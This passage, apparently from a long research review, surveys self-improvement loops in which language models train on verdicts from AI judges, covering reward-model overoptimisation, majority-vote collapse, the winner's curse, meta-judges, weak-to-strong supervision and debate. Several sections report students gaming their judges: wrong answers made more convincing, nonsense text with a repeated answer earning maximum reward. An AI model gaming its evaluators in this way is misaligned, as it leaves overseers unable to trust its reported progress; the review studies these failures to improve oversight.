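|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Copy of the student, 1.5 billion | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
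| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

The student gained about ten points on average when it judged itself and eleven with a judge twenty times as large. This is better evidence for small judges than the EvoLM results, because the scores from before training show that the student learned, and because the rubrics stayed the same while the judge changed.

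These scores came from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 grader, apparently the same model as the largest judge. This should have favored the student trained by that judge, so the small difference is more convincing. Self-judging also raised the student's HealthBench score, from 28.1% to 36.4%, under a grader from another company, Mistral. But Zhang and colleagues used only the Qwen grader to compare the judges.

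Neither grader was fully independent of the training judge, because both used the same kind of rubrics. They could detect a judge that applied the criteria badly, but might miss faults that no criterion covered. Zhang and colleagues present one response from a trained model, about medication to prevent malaria, as an example of accurate advice. It contains the claim that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two main parasites it names, and later the claim that chloroquine works against most strains of malaria. A grader that checks only whether a response mentions certain topics could overlook this contradiction.

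On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, a student trained on the science dataset scored 26.1%, compared with 24.7% when it trained on verdicts alone. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. These questions may be too hard for such a small student, but the result is not independent evidence that its scientific knowledge or reasoning improved much.

### Why rubrics failed to rescue another judge

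These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose 14-billion-parameter judge led to severe reward hacking even with a rubric for every request. One difference is that their judge gave its score immediately. EvoLM's judge has only 1.7 billion parameters, but it is prompted to assess each criterion in writing and add up the weighted results before giving a score. This gives it some opportunity to reason, and the rubric breaks the task into steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grad2Reward's judge, like Liu and colleagues' judge, doesn't write out any reasoning. But Grad2Reward's judge has a simpler task, since it assesses one criterion at a time instead of giving an overall score.

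Li and colleagues favour another explanation, that fixed criteria become easier to exploit as the student changes, while EvoLM's rubrics keep adapting. Their own results give this little support, because students trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 or the untrained Qwen3-8B didn't collapse either, although those rubric writers never adapted. The method also assumes that newer responses are better, so if the student learned a trick that fooled the judge, the rubric writer would be rewarded for criteria that favoured the trick.

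The length of training may also matter. Liu and colleagues trained their students for up to 1,200 steps, and the students' true quality rose before it fell. EvoLM trained its students for only 500 updates. The steps in the two experiments differ in size, so it isn't clear whether EvoLM stopped before a similar decline would have begun.

The most important difference may be what the two experiments measured. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge to score responses to a broad mix of user requests. Most of EvoLM's benchmarks have definite answers, and a student can keep answering those correctly while its open-ended responses get worse. Grad2Reward did test open-ended responses, but with graders that used the same kind of rubrics as the judge. On AlpacaEval, the EvoLM benchmark closest to Liu and colleagues' test, the trained rubrics had no advantage. The Qwen3-8B student scored 42.2% with them,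 45.5% with GPT-4.1's rubrics, and 45.9% with rubrics from its own untrained model.

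## Repeated rounds: when the student outgrows or exploits the judge

A judge's verdicts can go from useful to nearly worthless over a self-improvement loop, even if the judge stays the same, because the student's responses change. The responses become closer to one another in quality and less like those the judge learned from. Training also increases the share of responses that the judge overrates.

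Even an unbiased judge is less accurate when two responses are close in quality. Suppose the judge's impression of each response is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the responses differ in quality by 2, the judge picks the better one 92% of the time, and the student needs about 1.4 times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect judge. If they differ by only 0.5, the judge is right 64% of the time, and the student needs about 13 times as many. This slows learning, but responses unfamiliar to the judge and errors the student exploits can do more lasting damage.

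### How judges age

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges trained on responses from one generation of models evaluate responses from the next. They collected responses to competition mathematics problems from older or smaller models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and from newer or larger ones, which solved about 45%. The judges were given pairs of responses from the same model, one right and one wrong. Three judge models were each trained on the older responses in three ways, and all the resulting judges were less accurate on the newer responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

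The table shows the results for judges trained with DPO. The last column compares a judge trained on older and then newer responses with one trained only on newer responses.

| Judge | Change in accuracy from older to newer responses (points) | Gain on newer responses from training on them instead (points) | Shortfall after training on older, then newer responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | 3.3 |
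| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | 0.7 |

In each row, the gain from retraining exceeds the original loss, so a judge trained on similar responses found the newer ones no harder to judge. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge only imitates good verdicts, recovered just 0.3 to 2.0 points and left both smaller judges worse on newer responses than their predecessors had been on older ones.

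Most judges were also less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new responses to familiar questions, in one case by 10.2 points. A loop that writes new prompts every round gives the judge both new questions and new responses.

These losses are modest, but unlike a student in a self-improvement loop, the models that wrote the responses had not been trained to score well with the judges.

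### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of n responses. As optimisation continued, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell.

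They measured how far the responses had moved from the starting model's with a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. Two simple formulas fitted the change in gold score:

picking the best of n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how much the judge helps at first, and β describes how quickly that help declines. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β) above its starting value. If a better judge halves β, the student can move twice as far before its gold score starts to fall, and its maximum gain doubles.

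Larger reward models gave higher peaks in these experiments, so a weak judge both lowered the student's best performance and sent later training in the wrong direction. A larger student gained less from the same reward model but peaked at about the same distance, which suggests that size alone does not make a student exploit a judge sooner. Liu and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall with language models as judges.

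### Errors that become more convincing

When a model judges its own answers, the judge can improve along with the student, which might prevent exploitation. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with Qwen3 models of four sizes. Each model wrote four answers to each school-level word problem, judged them without an answer key, and was trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, Zhou measured true accuracy by exact matching against an answer key that neither the student nor the judge had seen. The table shows averages over three runs on 128 test problems.

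| Parameters | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | All answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0 | 15.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| 4 billion | 30.5 | 29.9 | 65.2 | 90.9 |
| 8 billion | 32.0 | 33.1 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| 14 billion | 42.2 | 39.1 | 60.8 | 92.2 |

Accuracy hardly moved, but by the end every judge approved at least 79% of the answers. To check whether the judges had become more lenient, Zhou used frozen copies of the original judges to score the new answers. The 8-billion-parameter copy accepted 93% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. Training had therefore made the wrong answers more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the increase.

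On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the 4-billion-parameter judge started with a J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.31. If the judge's errors were random, as Rad and colleagues assume, that would be enough for the student to improve. But J fell to 0.06 after training, which left the student almost nothing to learn from in another round.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence of how much the judge limited the student, because accuracy rose by only about 3 points even when Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead. Perfect verdicts would therefore have added little in such short training runs. But the judge's approval rate did not inflate in that experiment, which shows that the inflation came from optimising against the judge.

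The size of the inflation also depends on how often the student is wrong. If p is the student's accuracy, T the judge's true positive rate and F its false positive rate, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − p)F − p(1 − T)

The difference can never exceed 1 − p, the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the students answer in a format that suppressed reasoning. When a 4-billion-parameter student could reason at length, it started at 83.6% accuracy and the difference after training was only 8.6 points, compared with 73.5 points in the restricted format. The large differences are therefore a poor guide to easy problems that a student can work through in full, but the formula still allows large differences on problems at the edge of the student's ability.

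Whether the student exploits the judge also depends partly on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat. In the other two runs, approval did not rise.

### Why a panel shares the blind spot

A panel of judges should catch more errors if its members make different mistakes. Zhou had models from three families judge the 4-billion-parameter student's answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The table gives the results of one run on the full test set.

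| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| All three | 43.8 | 55.2 |

If the judges had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. The actual rates were only slightly below those for Llama alone, the strictest of the three. Even before training, the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, so the other two rejected few that Llama had accepted.

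Shared errors also make a panel of judges exploitable. Suppose half of a student's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but here they do so 36.5% of the time. If training raises the share of convincing errors from 50% to 90%, all three accept 66% of wrong answers, even though the judges haven't changed.

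Training directly on the panel's verdicts raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs. A 14-billion-parameter judge not used in the training also accepted 85% of them instead of 56%. Adding judges from more model families would help only if some of them rejected the wrong answers that the others accepted.

### Making the judge answer first

Separating the judge's own solution from the answer it was checking did help. When told to solve the problem before scoring, the 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a match, it accepted just 1.2% of them, even though it could see the student's answer.

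A judge that solves each problem itself can't have a false positive rate above the share of problems it gets wrong, which is about 7% for this judge. Its actual false positive rate was 71.9%, so it had not solved the problems independently, despite being instructed to.

Zhou then hid the student's answer from the judge and rewarded the student when its answer matched the judge's own. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented exploitation, but the student's accuracy still barely changed.

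Having the judge write its own solution first also needs a capable judge. In a programming test without training, judges chose among 16 programs for each problem. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the approval rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 58.8 percentage points, and by 63.7 points when the judge wrote its own solution first. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first reduced the excess from 37.8 to 22.7 points. The smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing programs with them did not help.

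### Majority votes as the judge

A self-improvement loop can replace the judge's verdicts with a vote among the student's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. They gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the rest.

Accepting only the most common answer gives perfect verdicts (J = 1) when that answer is right. But suppose 30% of the answers are right, 40% share one mistake and the other 30% are scattered. The vote then rejects every right answer and accepts 40 of every 70 wrong ones, so J is −0.57. Training strengthens the shared mistake, even if votes are right on most other problems.

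The early results were still good. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, roughly doubled its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside its training data. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy matched that of a student trained on true answers. Some of this gain may not have come from the votes, since Gupta and Joshi report that the same model also improves with random rewards.

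With the third and hardest training set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the student trained on true answers kept improving. The collapsed student wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because its repeated attempts at a problem all gave the same answer, it earned the maximum reward even though that answer was unrelated to the question.

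Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked when they kept 1% of the problems, with true answers, to detect the peak. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time.
- Taking all the votes from the starting model, before training, kept the student stable and gave results comparable to those from updated votes.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Choosing the problems on which the votes agreed most worked without any true answers.

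The first remedy adds outside information to the loop. The second adds none, and it prevents the labels from becoming more accurate as the student improves. That limitation did little harm in these experiments, which suggests that updating the votes had added more instability than new information.

### Accepting changes because of lucky scores

A loop can keep the wrong version of a model even when every verdict is correct, if it has too few verdicts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of tasks. They did not train the model's weights, and they used answer keys instead of a judge, so their results isolate the effect of chance.

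Suppose four rewrites are all exactly as good as the current instruction, but each measured difference has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring rewrite will appear, on average, about 5 points better than the current instruction. The option that scores best tends to have benefited from luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The loop adopts this rewrite and records an improvement, even though the new instruction is no better than the old one.

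In a study whose design they fixed in advance, Hu and Tang ran loops with 16, 64 or 256 scoring tasks and tested the final instructions on 600 others. The loop's own score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The smaller sets sometimes reduced real progress too. On question classification, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 points with 16 tasks and 24.2 with 256, but on school-level word problems the larger set brought no clear benefit.

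Harmful proposals make the problem worse. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction and used 16 tasks, its loops recorded average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but its true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

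Reusing the same tasks may also prevent a version that scored well by luck from being replaced. If luck has added 10 points to the current instruction's score, a rewrite that is really 5 points better will look 5 points worse unless it benefits from the same luck. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but did not isolate it as a cause. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably improve the final results.

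Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average exaggeration, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If a weak judge replaced the answer key, a loop would need more tasks for the same precision, roughly four times as many at a J of 0.5. But fresh tasks can reveal systematic errors only if something other than the training judge scores them.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

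An obvious way to help a fixed judge keep up with a changing student is to train the judge as well. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave one model three roles. As in the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, it wrote responses and scored them out of five. It then acted as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own judgments of the same response and choosing the one it considered more accurate. The chosen and rejected judgments formed DPO pairs for training the judge.

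Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each response 11 times. Judge training used the response whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The table compares this method with a self-rewarding loop that had no meta-judge. The win rates are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. Agreement is how often the judge preferred the same response as GPT-4 across 170 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

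| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding (%) | Win rate, with meta-judge (%) | Judge's agreement, self-rewarding (%) | Judge's agreement, with meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 53.0 | 57.4 |

The meta-judge's loop ended with a higher win rate, but the evidence that a better judge caused this is weaker. The final 4.5-point difference in agreement amounts to about eight of the 170 pairs. Most of the advantage in win rate appeared in round 4, although the researchers trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

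Wu and colleagues also found a reason why such a loop may not continue indefinitely. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge at first chose the higher-scoring one 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. This systematic error in the meta-judge trained the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving less room to separate good responses from better ones.

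The loop also started with human help, since the judge first trained on responses that people had ranked. Llama 2 70B had written the prompts. GPT-4 took no part in the training, so its judgments give some independent confirmation of the gain, but it can share preferences with the student's judge. The student's judge agreed more with human rankings at first, but this agreement did not keep improving in later rounds.

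### Pairs with a known order

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid using the judge's verdicts to train the judge. Their loop has a student, a judge and a third model, the challenger, which writes tasks. The challenger earns more when the judge gives the student low scores, with a penalty for repetitive tasks. The student then trains with GRPO on the tasks where the judge's scores for its responses vary most. Finally, the judge trains on pairs of responses whose order is supposed to follow from how the models produced them:

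- In role pairs, the student's response should beat the challenger's response to the same task, because only the student has trained to answer such tasks.
- In subtask pairs, the challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the student answers each part, and the challenger combines the answers. The result should beat the student's answer to the whole task in one attempt. For a family trip to Paris, for example, the parts included transport, hotels and daily activities.

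Role pairs show the judge responses below the student's current level, while subtask pairs are meant to show it responses above that level. Without subtask pairs, the judge might not recognise improvements the student has yet to make.

The assumed order was often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses without telling it which was supposed to win. In round 1, it preferred the expected winner in 87.9% of role pairs but only 21.1% of subtask pairs. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both, only about 55% of its first labels matched Opus's choices. Subtask pairs became reliable from round 4, once the student could solve the parts well, and agreement on them later reached 70% to 80%. Over the same period, agreement on role pairs fell to about 66%.

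The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero rewards agreement with a majority vote, and G-Zero trains on pairs of responses written with and without hints. The first column of scores averages benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second averages three benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
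|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero without subtask pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero without role pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in round 2. The version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. This is direct evidence that freezing the judge, rather than training it, can lower the level a student reaches.

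However, training the judge accounts for only part of J-Zero's lead over competing methods. With the judge frozen, J-Zero still achieved 82% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Removing either kind of pair reduced the gain less than freezing the judge did, so each kind helped on its own.

"Zero data" in the paper's title refers to the tasks and labels. The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences curated by people and AI. The loop therefore started with a lot of outside information about what people prefer, which neither rival had in this form.

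Several independent checks support the gains. A program can check mathematics answers and whether a response follows instructions. For open-ended tasks, the evaluators were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, neither of which was the training judge. The judge also improved, from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has the more polished style. A judge less swayed by polish should be harder to exploit, but Chu and colleagues did not search the student's responses for the kind of deception Liu and colleagues found.

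The researchers also used the benchmarks to help choose the final models. For every method, they stopped training when the average score in either group of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the last version before the decline. Choosing models this way could inflate their scores (the winner's curse), though probably not enough to explain gains of around ten points.

A judge with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 8 billion: the combined average of the two groups was 37.48 with the smaller judge and 37.59 with the larger. Training the smaller judge added 1.66 points over keeping it frozen, compared with 3.05 for the larger one. In this experiment, training the judge made more difference than its size.

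The choice of student mattered much more. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge, gained 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones. Unlike the Qwen models, it had already been instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning also left little to gain in Hiss and colleagues' experiments.

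## Weak-to-strong supervision: when a student can exceed its judge

A student trained on a judge's verdicts can become more accurate than the judge. If the student is a large language model, it may have already learned how to do the task in pre-training. The verdicts then only have to indicate which of its abilities to use, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way of studying this effect. The OpenAI team was concerned about future models whose work people could not reliably check, so as a stand-in they had small models supervise much larger ones.

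### Measuring the gap recovered

Each experiment has three steps:

1. A small model trains on correct labels, then labels a new set of examples. It serves as the weak supervisor.
2. A larger model, the student, trains on the small model's labels.
3. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

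If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers 0%, and one that does as well as it would if trained on correct labels recovers 100%. The measure doesn't reflect the size of that gap, so accuracies of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 50%.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. The table shows the results for three kinds of task.

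| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's confident predictions, even against the labels |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small differences in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
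| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, reinforcing confident predictions raised the median for the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

The poor result on preferences matters most for self-improvement, because a model that predicts preferences is a judge. When a small model supplied the labels, a larger judge kept only about a tenth of the advantage it would have had with correct labels. Burns and colleagues did not train a student against these judges, so their results don't show how well the judges would withstand exploitation.

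The language results may be too optimistic, since the students had probably seen similar questions in pre-training. An experiment with images avoided this problem by using a student that had learned from images without any labels. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on correct labels, so it recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9%.

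### Which errors the student copies

As with preference judgments, a student can average out random errors but may learn systematic ones. If its supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, the student can therefore recover the full gap when the errors are random and examples are plentiful. It can also recover none of the gap, if the supervisor is always wrong on certain topics and the student learns to reproduce its labels faithfully.

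Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with artificial errors and found that students exceeded their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate. When weaker models supplied the labels, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Errors that come from a small model's limitations may be hard for a large model to reproduce.

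The students still copied some errors from the weak labels. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preferences and 15 on the language questions, but finding that point required correct labels.

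Another test supports the idea that weak labels can bring out knowledge the student already has. A simple classifier, trained on correct labels to read answers from a model's internal activations, was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though many were wrong.

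### A bound on the student's error

A bound due to Charikar and colleagues expresses the same idea mathematically. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between the predictions of f and g, s the supervisor, h the trained student and t the truth. Then

d(h, t) ≤ d(s, t) − d(h, s)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

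The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The truth is among the functions the student can learn from its existing internal features.
- Those functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels, which in practice requires a lot of data.

The proof is geometric. Since h is the closest point in the set to s, the lines from h to s and from h to t form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from s to t is then at least the squared distance from s to h plus the squared distance from h to t.

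If the supervisor's errors have no pattern that the student can learn, the closest function is the truth, so the disagreement is 0.20 and the student's error is zero. If the student can reproduce every error, the disagreement is zero and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary training on unlimited weak labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

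The convexity assumption is reasonable when training changes only a final linear layer, but it generally fails when training changes the whole network. The first assumption fails if the student lacks the necessary knowledge, in which case its disagreements with the supervisor may be its own mistakes.

### Deciding when to overrule the supervisor

More recent methods try to estimate where the supervisor is wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for such methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a newer one with 4 billion. On a set of chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

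One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, uses the student's own knowledge. Before training, the student gives its preference between two responses under several different prompts. The method then estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies with each model's confidence and with whether the two models agree. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method gives the student's preference more weight in a revised label. The student trains on these labels and then helps revise them again.

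The 97% overstates what a supervisor could achieve alone, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against correct labels. Those labels would not be available if nobody could judge the student's work. Picking the best of many scores also favours lucky results.

Results on other tasks were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. A second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse on code, where its initial predictions were much poorer. When Wen and colleagues tried the 78% method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within noise. They found that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because of how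 they had asked the model for those preferences.

### Repairing examples instead of training on preferences

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied weak supervision in the usual two stages of training. The student first imitated answers written by a smaller model, then trained with DPO on pairs of its own responses that another small model had compared. The tasks were school-level word problems, database queries and safe instruction following. In one of the four combinations of models and tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on word problems.

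In all four combinations, imitation made the student more accurate than the model that had written its examples, though still much less accurate than a student trained on correct answers. DPO then improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. On the word problems, DPO did improve the same student when the comparisons were perfect, so the unreliable comparisons were at least part of the reason it had helped so little.

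If the penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point is weak, the student exploits errors in the comparisons, but if it is strong, the student can't move far enough to unlearn the mistakes it picked up during imitation.

Iterative label refinement uses the same comparisons to repair the examples. The student writes an alternative to each example, which replaces the original if the judge prefers it. A new student then trains on the revised set, so it isn't penalized for diverging from the previous student.

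The judge can make mistakes, but it must be accurate enough for the filtered set to be better than the student's alternatives alone. Suppose 30% of the examples and 40% of the student's alternatives are right, independently of each other. Both are right for 12% of prompts, and exactly one is right for 46%. If the judge picks the right one in 70% of the pairs where only one is right, then 12% + 0.7 × 46%, or about 44%, of the filtered set is right. If the judge guesses, only 35% is right, which is worse than the 40% from using all the student's alternatives. To beat that 40%, the judge has to pick correctly in about 61% of these pairs.

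Label refinement did better than DPO in all four combinations and in a test where people working under time limits supplied the answers and comparisons. But the improvements were small. When the 2-billion-parameter model supervised the 7-billion-parameter one on word problems, accuracy stayed between about 35% and 39% with either method.

Ye and colleagues conclude that comparisons may be better used to repair data than to train the student directly. Their evidence supports this for DPO with poor starting examples, but not for every method that trains on a judge's verdicts. J-Zero, for example, kept improving for ten rounds with GRPO.

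In reinforcement learning, the student's starting abilities also determine how much weak supervision can achieve. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers Qwen and Llama models trained with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that needed no answer key. The models that failed to generalise lacked faithful reasoning, meaning their written steps did not support their final answers. Fine-tuning them first on worked reasoning enabled them to generalise under all three kinds of weak supervision, but fine-tuning on the same prompts without the reasoning did not.

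### A judge that solves fewer problems than its student

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from a judge that appears weaker than its student. On the 20 problems of a 2025 qualifying exam for a university integration contest, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 42%. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from a DeepSeek reasoning model, scored 50%.

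The student then trained with GRPO on generated practice problems, and GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The student reached an average of 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money. The exam has only 20 problems, so the student's initial lead over its judge was less than two problems, and its gain was between three and four. The practice problems were also designed to resemble the exam's, which may have helped.

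These scores show that GPT-4o was slightly worse at solving integrals, but they don't show that it was worse at judging solutions. A model has to integrate by parts to find that the integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x, but it only has to differentiate that answer to check it. A model that often fails to solve integrals may therefore still be reliable at checking solutions.

Other results in the paper suggest that GPT-4o was a capable judge of this material. On simpler integrals, even an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters accepted only about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected only about 10% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.8. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o harder to fool than the Qwen models and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. It may well have been the better judge of the two. If so, the experiment shows the benefit of an easy check more than the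 power of a weak judge. Settling this would require comparing both models' J on the same solutions.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In a puzzle where the student had to reach a target number by combining given numbers, the ordinary Qwen model judged its own answers. It learned to exploit the judge with three of the four prompts tested, but with the most explicit prompt it improved by about 20%, as it did when a program checked the answers.

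On the integration exam, the ordinary Qwen model also improved by judging itself, gaining 8 points to reach 43%. Its score then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect the frozen judge was the cause, but they did not test this by training the judge as well.

### Debate and collaboration between stronger models

Where checking is harder, other models can help the judge. In debate, proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In consultancy, a single system argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both methods across many tasks, with weak language models as judges.

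*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the good results for debate came from tasks where the judge could not read a text that the debaters had. When the judge had the same information but less ability, debate sometimes did worse than letting the judge answer alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) highlights another finding by Kenton and colleagues, that a consultant allowed to choose its own side was hard to beat reliably.

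Recchia and colleagues found similar problems with human judges. Participants assessed answers from a version of GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Showing them arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

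Jiang and colleagues propose that the two stronger models cooperate instead. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step on which they disagree, and keeps its answer or adopts the other one. After up to five turns, a weaker model gives the final answer. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The table shows accuracy averaged over three question sets and two weak judges.

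| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Both models argue separately | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
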